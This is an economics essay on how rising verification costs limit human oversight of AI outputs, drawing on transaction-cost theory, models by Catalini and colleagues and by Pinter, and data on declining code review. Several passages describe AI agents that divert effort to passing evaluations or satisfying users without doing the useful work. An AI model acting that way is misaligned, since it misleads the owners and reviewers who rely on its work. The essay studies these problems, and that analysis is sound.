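# Rising verification costs as a limit on human oversight of AI outputs

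## Verification as a transaction cost

Verification cost is everything that a person or organisation uses to find out whether a piece of work is correct and does what the person who asked for it wanted, including working time, expertise, tests, and the wait for results. Production cost is the cost of generating the work, whether a person or an AI system does it. AI systems that write text, code and analysis on request have made the production cost of many kinds of office work very low, but a careful check still takes the time of somebody who understands the work. An organisation that generates more than its people can check must either let some outputs through unchecked or check everything less thoroughly. Both are forms of rationed oversight, in which the supply of competent checking limits how much AI work people can rely on with good reason.

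Economists studied this problem long before AI, in car repair, medicine and fruit markets. They treat checking as a transaction cost, which is a cost of dealing with someone else, such as finding a supplier or agreeing terms, rather than a cost of production. Transaction costs help explain why some work happens inside firms, why sellers grade fruit and why canners protect their brand names. The same reasoning bears on who should check an AI system's work and when it makes sense to rely on it unchecked.

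### Principals, agents and the parts of a check

A principal delegates a task to an agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The agent usually knows things about the work that the principal does not. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, give the example of a car mechanic, who can overstate costs or carry out needless repairs because the customer cannot see what happens in the workshop. They draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow for the point that a principal "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance", because the principal chose the agent for knowledge the principal lacks. Even a customer who understands engines depends on the mechanic to look under the bonnet, and one who insisted on watching every step might gain nothing by delegating the job.

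Arrow's point is a stronger objection to watching the work than to checking the result. Some results, such as a filled-in crossword or a program with a good set of tests, are much easier to check than to produce, so people can delegate the work and still check the result thoroughly.

A mechanic knows what the customer does not, but when the agent is a large neural network, possibly nobody has the information the principal lacks. Dowding and Taylor cite some 175 billion calculations behind each word ChatGPT generates. An engineer could follow these in principle, but only by redoing the agent's work by hand. Their analysis leaves out systems that form their own aims and conceal them, which would be even harder to check.

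To check an output, a person has to find out what the principal wanted, test the output against that, and decide when to stop.

Finding out what the principal wanted is often hard. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between cases where the principal could not put all their preferences into words and cases where the AI agent misread the words they did use. Better models reduce misreading but may not help with unstated preferences. One example in the paper comes from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. A worker wrote that they liked games and puzzles and refused tasks that ran over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. From this, a language model could rank the available tasks and guess that the worker would also dislike recording video. But the instructions would omit any preference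 the worker had never noticed, and a checker who had only those instructions would miss it too. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help people discover such preferences, as when a home-buying assistant notices that a client keeps favouring houses near parks.

Testing the output is difficult for a different reason, because the attributes that are easy to measure are seldom the ones people value. *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) gives the example of an orange. Anyone can weigh one, but the skin hides the pulp. Length and polish are similarly easy to judge in a written report, but they are seldom what the reader values.

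A simple calculation illustrates when to stop checking. Let p be the chance that an output contains a fault, d the chance that a check finds an existing fault, L the loss if the fault gets through, and c the cost of one check. A check is worth making as long as p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose p is 10%, d is 60%, L is $1,000 and c is $20. The first check saves $60 on average, which is more than it costs. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), about 4.3%, and another check of the same quality is worth about $26. After two clean checks, a third is worth only about $10, so a sensible reviewer stops, with a chance of about 1.7% that the fault is still there. This assumes that each check has a fresh chance of finding the fault. In practice, a reviewer who rereads a page tends to miss the same faults, so the value of repeated checks falls faster. The reviewer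 also has to guess p, which may be the hardest number to estimate for a new AI system.

### Coase, Barzel and the cost of measuring

Transaction cost economics began with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, a manager can move a worker to another department by giving an order, without any change in prices. Coase answered that using the market is costly because people must discover prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some of that expense, but the buyer often does not know in advance which of several courses the supplier should take. The contract therefore sets limits and leaves the buyer to decide the details later. Where the buyer directs the work in this way, Coase says, a firm may emerge. A request to an AI system is similar in that the user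 states the limits and settles the details draft by draft.

Shahidi and colleagues count monitoring among the sources of transaction costs that AI agents could handle at very low marginal cost. If they are right, verification costs will fall along with production costs, but only for the parts of a check that a machine can do and that the principal has reason to trust it with.

Barzel read Coase as identifying the costs of discovering prices and of contracting, and added the cost of measurement. His example of a grocer selling oranges shows why it matters who measures. Suppose the grocer sells a bin of mixed oranges at one price per pound. Buyers pick through it, and a buyer who wants only the best quarter expects to inspect four oranges for each one bought. The next customer inspects the rejected fruit again. If the grocer sorts the oranges beforehand, just finely enough that picking through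 a grade isn't worth a buyer's trouble, each orange is examined only once. Competition pushes sellers to sort because it gives the lowest total of price and measuring cost. The argument holds even when measurement is expensive, as long as it costs the seller no more than it costs the buyers.

Real goods have many attributes, and buyers who care about one that the seller did not sort by will keep picking through the goods. They will also keep picking if they don't believe the seller. Barzel points out that a shop can deceive customers by chilling only the bottles nearest the door, and a rope maker by strengthening only the exposed end that customers test.

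Asking a model for four drafts and keeping the best is much like sorting through the orange bin, because the drafts are nearly free to produce but take time to read. A provider that measures a model's error rate on tax questions before release can spare thousands of customers from measuring it themselves, which is the saving Barzel described. A memo written for a single reader involves no repeated checking to save, because nobody else was going to inspect it. Testing the model in general also doesn't establish whether that particular memo is right.

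Barzel also uses the difficulty of measurement to explain why firms exist. If independent workers make cloth in stages, a spinner sells to a weaver and the weaver to a dyer. None of them has any reason to shirk, since each lives on what they sell. But if unfinished cloth is hard to value, buyers must judge it by the materials and labour that went into it. The dyer must then watch the spinner as well as the weaver, because the weaver gains from overstating what the spinner put in. Each extra stage adds more duplicate monitoring. An employer avoids this duplication by watching every stage once, and pays workers for their input because their output is too costly to measure.

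In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, whom Barzel quotes, described this as a problem of metering, in which an organisation has to measure what its members contribute and reward them accordingly. Sometimes a market price does this without supervision. A farmer who grows a tenth more wheat earns a tenth more. But if the quality of the wheat varies in subtle ways that depend on how the farmer grew it, a buyer may do better to take over the farm and supervise the growing.

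Supervising inputs is a weaker substitute for checking outputs when the worker is an AI system. A person's hours at a desk are some evidence of effort, but a model's running time is poor evidence that its answer is right. Records of the documents it opened and the tools it used are more helpful. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that organisations need this kind of evidence as well as evidence about the output, because an AI system can take different steps each time it handles the same request.

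### What a user can judge, and when

Goods differ in when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out a classification that they trace to Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics buyers already know. Clothes are search goods, which buyers have to inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality buyers learn only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. For example, the owner of a repaired car knows that it runs but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe the customer's concern as continuing after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

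AI outputs fall into all of these classes, and a single output can fall into several. Code that comes with good tests is close to a search good in the respects the tests cover, because the user can run them before accepting the code. The user finds out by experience whether the code will be easy to change next year, and a security hole may stay hidden for good if no attacker ever finds it.

A legal brief has search, experience and credence attributes. Its citations are search attributes because anybody with a legal database can confirm before filing that the cases exist, but people still skip the search. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a US court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted case citations invented by an AI system. The judge's response to the argument is an experience attribute, known only months later. Whether a better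 argument was available is close to a pure credence attribute, at least for the client.

A strategy memo is among the hardest AI outputs to verify. The company that follows its advice sees one result, perhaps years later, and that result also depends on competitors, interest rates and luck. The company never learns what would have happened if it had followed the opposite advice. Waiting is a slow way to verify an experience good, but it reveals very little about the quality of a strategy memo.

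A product's class also depends on the buyer. Barzel notes that patients with chronic illnesses learn from experience to judge their treatment better than people with a sudden complaint. An editor who commissions similar AI summaries every week can likewise learn where they tend to go wrong, provided the faults eventually show up. If they never do, the editor learns nothing about them and may become more confident in the summaries than their record justifies.

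### Checking in-house or buying it in

An organisation can have its own staff check AI work or pay someone else to do it. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) offers a method for making such choices, which describes transactions by three attributes: how uncertain they are, how often they recur, and how far they require durable investments specific to that relationship. An investment is specific if it would lose much of its value in any other use. Skills can be specific too, such as the shorthand two companies develop over years of dealing with each other.

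Williamson's argument depends mostly on specificity. When neither side has invested much in the relationship, each can go elsewhere, which discourages both from taking advantage of the other. Once they have made specific investments, leaving is difficult, and they have reason to haggle over the gain from every change of plan. A company that owns both sides can settle the matter by instruction. However, an outside supplier can work at a larger scale by pooling the demands of many customers whose busy periods fall at different times. Williamson therefore expects companies to bring a transaction in-house when it is highly specific and recurs often enough to repay the cost of a special arrangement. The table applies his categories to some illustrative checking jobs.

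| Checking job | Knowledge specific to one buyer | Frequency | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that cited cases exist | Little or none | Any | Ordinary purchase |
| Assessing a custom-built system before launch | Some or much | Occasional | Contract, with a neutral third party to evaluate performance |
| Reviewing changes to one client's software | Some | Recurrent | Long-term contract between independent firms |
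| Judging drafts by a company's unwritten standards | Much | Recurrent | In-house |

Hua applies the same three attributes to AI work and reaches a simpler conclusion, that organisations should keep verification in-house because it scores high on all three. Verification requires specialised expertise, such as a physician's ability to notice an invented drug dosage. AI systems fail in ways that no contract can list in advance. An organisation that uses AI at scale also has to check the outputs hundreds or thousands of times a day.

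The argument is wrong about expertise. A pharmacist who can spot an impossible dose can do so for any hospital, and a lawyer who recognises a fake citation can do so for any client. Such skill is scarce and expensive, but it moves easily between buyers, which makes it the opposite of specific in Williamson's sense. Hua contrasts expert staff with "a market of generic reviewers", but markets also sell expert review. Without specificity, uncertainty and frequency no longer favour in-house checking. Williamson states that greater uncertainty does not drive standardised transactions out of the market, because each side can still replace the other. Frequent purchases, if anything, favour the market, since regular customers can use their own experience to decide whether to return. Some of Hua's own evidence supports this view. It includes commercial platforms that audit AI-written legal drafts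 for citation accuracy, and a law firm that subscribes to one is buying verification on the market.

Some of the knowledge needed for a check is specific to the company, such as how an old codebase fits together, what a client was told last year and what the board meant by its question. Most of this knowledge helps establish what the principal wanted. A company could reasonably buy a citation check or a security scan but judge for itself whether a memo answers the question.

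A better argument for in-house checking is that the quality of a check is hard to measure. Williamson's regular customer learns from experience, but checking is often itself a credence good, because a report that finds no faults looks the same whether the reviewer read every line of a clean document or read nothing. An employer who cannot measure the quality of a check can at least supervise the person who makes it. Barzel, in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, adds that employees gain little from manipulating goods or information about them, and regards measurement cost as a more general idea than specific assets. Supervision is also limited, since a manager can see that a reviewer opened the file but not how closely they read it.

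Hydari and Muzaffar approach the choice differently, by separating who carries out a task from who must answer for it afterwards. Their concept of verification cost covers whether an organisation could defend an output as well as whether the output is correct. They call the cost low when inspection, comparison with a source or a statistical sample is enough, and high when verification takes professional judgement or an expensive trail of review. They also consider "responsibility transferability", meaning how far the duty to stand behind an output can pass to another party. If verification is costly, or if responsibility cannot be transferred, they expect the organisation to remain accountable even when it outsources the work. For example, a firm might use an outside AI service for document extraction but keep the sign-off on an audit.

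This theory has worked illustrations, but its propositions still need testing against data. It does capture how a buyer can outsource checking and still be held responsible, which a plain choice between making and buying leaves out. For example, a hospital can pay an outside specialist to reread its scans and remain the party that the patient sues. The theory also allows that warranties, certificates and insurance can make responsibility easier to transfer.

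### Relying on work without inspecting it

People routinely rely on work they haven't checked. Dowding and Taylor distinguish dyadic trust, which grows between two parties through aligned incentives or repeated dealings, from institution-based trust, which rests on the rules and organisations around them. Someone who buys coffee from a stranger has no evidence about that barista and relies instead on food safety standards, trading laws and competition from nearby cafés. Airline passengers depend on institutions much more heavily, and few of them could check an aircraft even if they had access to it.

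Such institutions often pass on a verdict without the knowledge behind it. A buyer learns from a certificate that a product passed, and a rating reduces a long inspection to a number. Dowding and Taylor see this as a way around the opacity of AI systems, because an assessor can evaluate a system without understanding it. They point to audit studies in social science. In the best-known one, researchers sent American employers fictional CVs that were identical except for the names, and applicants with stereotypically white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The researchers could measure this difference without knowing how the employers made their decisions. An assessor can vary the inputs to an AI system in the same way and compare the outputs.

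Dowding and Taylor acknowledge that an assessment for a general audience is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether a system serves their own aims. The method also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in ordinary use.

Four kinds of trust institution could let people rely on AI work they have not inspected themselves. All four still require some checking, but they differ in who checks, how much and when. In a spot audit, a checker fully inspects a random sample of outputs, and any fault found has a consequence. Reputation lets people judge a producer by its past record, which gives the producer something to lose. A bond is money or another asset that the producer sets aside in advance and forfeits if somebody proves misconduct, and escrow and insurance put money behind the work in related ways. An intermediary is a third party that checks once on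 behalf of the many people who rely on the result.

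## How falling production costs lead to rationed checking

The rule that a check is worth making while p × d × L is greater than c does not include production cost. A company that once paid a consultant $2,000 for a market report and now gets one from an AI system for $2 has just as much reason to check the report as before, provided the error rate and the stakes are the same.

People ask AI systems for things they would never have paid a person to write, such as a summary of every meeting, and it is sensible to leave many of these unchecked. If a wrong summary costs $20 to fix, 10% of summaries are wrong, and a check catches 60% of errors, then each check saves $1.20 on average. That is less than the $1.67 cost of two minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour.

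Better models also make it more reasonable to skip checks. Suppose again that p is 10%, d is 60%, L is $1,000 and a check costs $20. If the company checks each output, it still expects to lose $40 per output to faults the reviewer misses, for a total cost of $60. If a new model has an error rate of 2%, a check would prevent only $12 of expected loss, which is less than the check costs. The company therefore stops checking, and its expected cost per output falls to $20. Unchecked work doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong, but the company has to know that the error rate is 2%, and it learns this mainly by checking outputs.

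### Forty hours of review

Lower production costs affect checking mostly by increasing the number of outputs to check. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and a full check takes one hour. If the team produces 40 outputs a week, its reviewers can check them all. If AI raises the number to 400, they can check one in ten fully, give each output six minutes, or let a queue build up. The queue would grow by 360 outputs a week and reach 18,720 after a year, which is nine years' work for the same reviewers.

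Suppose 10% of outputs contain a fault (p) and a full check catches 60% of faults (d). If the team produces 40 outputs and fully checks them all, there are four faults on average, of which reviewers find 2.4 and miss 1.6. If it produces 400 outputs and fully checks a random 40, reviewers still find only 2.4 faults on average, but there are now 40, so 37.6 get through. That is more than twenty times as many missed faults from ten times as much work.

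Whether six minutes per output would work better depends on the kind of fault. If a quick look finds 15% of faults, the reviewers catch six of the 40, but if it finds 3%, they catch about one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) divides the verification of scientific work into components. A reader can settle some of these by skimming, but others need close engagement with the argument. Reviewers could also choose which outputs to check. If they could pick 40 outputs, half of them faulty, full checks would catch 12 faults.

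The team could hire more reviewers. At $50 an hour, and with L at $1,000, each check costs $50 and prevents $60 of loss, so hiring nine more people full time would save money. That would end rationing if equally good reviewers were available at that price, but rationing would continue if they charged more than $60 an hour or took years to train.

Predicting whether a firm will ration checking requires comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents, and the number of outputs with the reviewer hours available. Rationing is commonly explained by checking now costing more than production, but that is neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI translation of a medicine label might cost five cents to generate and $50 to check, but a company that needs 30 labels a week and could lose $100,000 from a mistake will still check every one. An engineering drawing might cost $500 to produce and $50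 to check, but a firm with 60 drawings a week and a single reviewer would still have to ration.

The ratio of verification cost to production cost determines how much an organisation gains from even cheaper production. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, considers a system that verifies every candidate it generates. If generating a candidate costs $1 and verifying it costs $19, a budget of $1,000 pays for 50 candidates. Making generation free raises that to only 52. The rate of discovery then depends almost entirely on how fast the system can verify. If the system verifies only some of its candidates, the best way to divide spending between generation and verification depends on how well it can rank candidates beforehand, and *NOVA* gives no general formula for this division.

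*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) applies similar reasoning to retrieval, a common remedy for unreliable AI answers in which the system finds documents to support them. Retrieval can produce many plausible sources with little effort, but someone still has to read and compare them, and has time for only a few.

### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this problem from one team to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The paper assigns every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify.

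The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power and knowledge. As computing power grows, this cost falls for every task. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback delay ÷ experience.

The wage is what an expert checker earns. The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether an output was good, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the result without waiting for it.

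Experts check faster but also charge more, so greater experience does not always make a check cheaper. Suppose one checker has four times the experience of another and earns eight times as much per hour. The more experienced checker needs a quarter of the time, but the check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease" and expect it in fields where pay rises faster than experience.

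Multiplying the wage by the delay is a strong assumption, because a reviewer who approves a strategy memo can do other work during the three years before the results come in. The paper's justification is that the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome until then and expects payment for carrying the risk. But that risk depends on how likely the memo is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost, and the formula includes neither.

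The model then sorts tasks by comparing these costs with two limits. It is worth automating a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. It is worth verifying the result if that costs less than the verification budget, which is the most that anyone would pay to make sure of it. In the check-or-skip condition, p × d × L plays the part of that budget. From these comparisons come three shares:

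- m_A is the share of tasks that are worth automating.
- m_H is the share that people can affordably verify.
- s_v is the share for which both are true.

The measurability gap is m_A minus m_H. The two limits also divide tasks into four zones, which the paper calls the safe industrial zone (cheap to automate and affordable to verify), the runaway risk zone (cheap to automate but too expensive to verify), the human artisan zone (affordable to verify but too expensive to automate) and the pure tacit zone (too expensive to automate or verify).

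### Four tasks and a gap of zero

The following example uses invented prices to put one task in each zone. For each task, a person would charge $50 and the verification budget is $30.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices into the accounts | $1 | $5 | Safe industrial |
| Writing a long-term strategy memo | $2 | $400 | Runaway risk |
| Fixing a leaking tap | $300 | $5 | Human artisan |
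| Settling a family quarrel over a business | $500 | $600 | Pure tacit |

Two of the four tasks are worth automating, so m_A is one half. People can afford to verify two of the four, so m_H is also one half, and the measurability gap is zero. But the strategy memo, which is a quarter of all tasks, is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify.

The leaking tap counts towards m_H although no AI system is doing the job, so it cancels out the memo in the measurability gap and hides the problem. In general, the gap equals the runaway risk zone minus the human artisan zone. The difference m_A − s_v measures the runaway risk zone alone, and here it is one quarter.

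The measurability gap can also grow without any increase in danger. Suppose cheaper robots bring the cost of automating tap repairs down to $20. People can still check a tap for $5, so the newly automated task is safe. The measurability gap rises from zero to one quarter, but m_A − s_v does not change.

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that m_A − s_v drives the risk. They use the gap as an approximation, which becomes exact once AI can do every task cheaply and the artisan zone is empty. Until then, using the gap instead of m_A − s_v affects their results. In their model, alignment, meaning how closely AI agents follow what people intended, decays over time at a rate that depends on the gap. The gap is zero for the four tasks above, so alignment does not decay in the model, even though nobody is checking the memos.

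### Why firms deploy work they cannot verify

A firm can still use AI for tasks in the runaway risk zone because it saves nearly the whole wage and may pay for only part of any damage. If it bears a fraction f of the loss L, it will check only when f × p × d × L is greater than c. When a $20 check would prevent $60 of loss, a firm that bears less than a third of the loss does better by skipping it, even though the check would save society three times what it costs.

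Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call the one created by unverified AI work the "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty work looks good until the damage appears. Their examples include software that passes all its functional tests but contains a deep security flaw, and an AI tutor that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers. They calculate the externality by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that is unverified and by the degree of misalignment. For 1,000 units of AI work, with 40% unverified and 10% misalignment, the externality is 40 units.

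In this calculation, s_v must mean the verifiable share of AI's work, although the paper first defines it as a share of all tasks. In the four-task example, AI does two tasks and people can verify one of them, so half of AI's work is unverified. Using the share of all tasks would put the unverified share at three quarters.

In the paper's model, firms spend more on verification when they face more liability or deploy more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned. With no liability, they have no reason to spend more than the bare minimum. Experts therefore end up checking work in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where mistakes are expensive for the firm that makes them. Even there, according to the paper, firms will be able to check only a sample of the work, because the number of experts cannot grow as fast as AI output.

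A firm's checks may also benefit its competitors, which can use the resulting tools, precedents and knowledge about failures without paying. If buyers cannot tell verified work from unverified work, they will not pay extra for verified work, and careful sellers lose business to cheaper ones. The paper recommends liability rules that make firms bear more of the loss, and predicts that some firms will compete by guaranteeing their AI's results.

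The historical cases in the paper support only parts of this argument. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, after its pricing model had systematically overvalued homes. This shows how an automated system can build up hidden losses, but Zillow bore those losses itself, so the case is a poor example of an externality. In an interview for Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini points to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and US share prices collapsed within minutes. That crash did harm outsiders, but it is less clear that any firm had considered a check and decided to skip it.

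### Is the cost of checking fixed by biology?

Catalini and colleagues describe the cost to verify as "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. Their formula suggests a weaker conclusion, since better monitoring and records can shorten the feedback delay and training can add experience, as they argue when discussing policy. Their prediction that AI will outpace checking therefore rests on the assumption that computing power will grow faster than these improvements arrive.

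The model also takes wages and verification budgets as given. If AI lowered skilled professionals' pay, an hour of their checking would cost less. If it made good checkers scarce, their pay would rise, making checking more expensive at first but also attracting more people to the job. The paper discusses the risk that automation will leave too few experienced people to do this work, but it does not calculate where wages would settle.

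Another difficulty is partly a matter of definition. The paper counts a check as production once a machine can do it, as when a program runs a set of tests. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet measure, so it will always look like a bottleneck, however small it becomes. The model does allow firms to use AI as the checker, but the authors regard this as a false economy because the checker may share the producer's blind spots.

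The way people present their work also affects how much work it takes to check. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era*, an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. If five extra hours of the author's time would save 15 minutes for each of 200 people checking a paper, those readers would save 50 hours in total. Barzel makes the same argument for sorting oranges before they go on sale.

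The paper gives much more evidence about production than about checking. Murray picks out two of the figures it cites. Accuracy on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. Employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by around 16%. Neither figure measures the cost of a check or how it has changed.

The paper also has more relevant evidence. It notes that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output a user can judge in seconds. This fits the model, but a simpler explanation would be that these were the things early systems could do. The paper also cites field experiments from 2023 in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants could not reliably tell which tasks AI would do badly. This makes p hard to guess, so it is hard to decide what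 to check. To show that the gap is widening, researchers would need to measure how many hours it takes to verify comparable AI outputs year after year.

### Judgment and the hours to use it

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model AI tools that replace skill in carrying out a task. In the model, these tools may or may not make judgment in general more valuable, depending on the kind of tool. They always increase the value of what the paper calls "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise an opportunity to start or improve something.

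Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will increasingly spot such opportunities themselves, and that even a person with excellent judgment has limited time. Someone who can assess one agent's work well may be unable to assess the work of a hundred running at once. The reviewers on the forty-hour team, for example, are just as skilled when they face 400 outputs as when they face 40, but they have no more time to check them.

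That reply explains why judgment can be scarce, but it does not establish that AI will take over judgment. The two theories are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. If AI makes a person's eye for opportunities more valuable, each hour they spend checking takes them away from more valuable work. This raises the opportunity cost of checking, so people with good judgment have more reason to skip it.

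Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions. This is another form of the check-or-skip condition, since a better decision may not be worth the time it takes.

### Market prices and diverted effort

The faults described so far could have been honest mistakes. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices can restrain AI agents that divert effort from the work their owners want. A coding agent might, for example, spend its computing time on passing an evaluation without producing working software.

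In the model, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, which an agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task, which has no value to the owner. The owner knows this objective but cannot directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

Falling wages limit how much agents divert. When agents divert more, people have less useful AI work to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting it. This holds only if the agent's objective includes profit, because an agent that pursued only the proxy score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

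Shared risk, by contrast, increases diversion. Pinter assumes that diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output. Such a loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, because the agent has already passed its test. As the chance of a loss grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent relative to diversion.

This feedback can produce several outcomes from the same starting conditions. In one example, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another. Firms may also buy too much AI capacity, because each ignores its effect on wages and the shared risk. In another example, they install 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people.

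That result can reverse when there are two industries, such as one that makes devices and one that makes the software for them. Extra AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the software firms' agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, this gain outweighs the extra diversion in the device industry, so a little more capacity there makes people better off.

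Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Under their central answers, agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are guesses, and Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an input to the calculation. In two of the models' 36 scenarios, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

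In the model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that only appears to work. This verification reduces the agent's incentive to divert, whereas a check in the forty-hour example finds faults.

More spending on this kind of verification does not necessarily raise welfare. Each owner decides how much to buy assuming that wages will stay the same. But when every firm verifies more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which restores part of the agents' incentive to divert, so owners get less for their money than they expected. If there were no risk of a common loss, a slight cut in verification by all firms would make people better off. But extra verification also makes such a loss less likely, so its overall effect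 on welfare could be positive or negative.

Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that firms always verify too little when they bear only part of the harm. Their model holds wages fixed, while Pinter's includes the rise in wages. Theirs also includes a side effect that Pinter's leaves out, which is that one firm's checks provide tools and knowledge to others.

Pinter finds a clear gain from moving money from AI capacity to verification. Suppose firms have 100 units of capacity, of which agents use 90 for useful work and divert 10. If the firms cut capacity to 98 and spend the savings on verification, which keeps useful work at 90, diversion falls to 8. Because useful output is unchanged, it does not push up wages, which would cancel the benefit. The lower common risk then encourages agents to do more useful work. The result holds for small shifts that all firms make together, starting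 from the amounts they would have chosen for themselves.

How much review time an organisation can gain by producing fewer outputs depends on what it spends on AI. If the forty-hour team pays $2 for each output, producing 100 fewer a week saves $200, which is enough for four more hours of review. A firm that spends millions on AI agents can shift much more money to review.

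## Where human checking is already rationed

Most measurements of rationed checking come from software, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change and when. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request". A colleague may comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it, and somebody then merges it into the main code. Researchers can count the pull requests that had a human reviewer and the comments the reviewer wrote, but counting the faults that reached the main code is much harder.

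### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

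AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, relative to that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5 times. The exact effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI, but reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

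The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the change.

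| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed had risen about ninefold. Most of the extra human review was light. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals may or may not reflect a careful reading.

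Less human review did not lead to a visible jump in failures. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer's bug fixes had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Bug fixes therefore made up a larger share of the work. The researchers could not tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones, and they identified bug fixes partly from titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

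There is fairly good evidence that quality did not collapse, but it cannot rule out a slower decline. Reverts miss hidden security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught many of the faults that people would have found, but the study did not test how good these reviewers were.

### Review rates in public AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for the same pattern in public code in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes requiring developers to explain their work to auditors. They examined 1,278 repositories (project folders) from prominent AI developers and another 857 AI repositories from larger organisations. They compared early 2024, before AI agents that write whole changes were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its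 author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

People reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The share that involved AI is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

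The gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of core contributors. In June 2026, for example, the unweighted review rates were 71.2% for AI changes and 78.8% for the others, but the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. Without weighting, a few projects that merge thousands of changes can outweigh hundreds of less active ones. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code for the number of people they have. Inside their own company, He and colleagues similarly found that people were no less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

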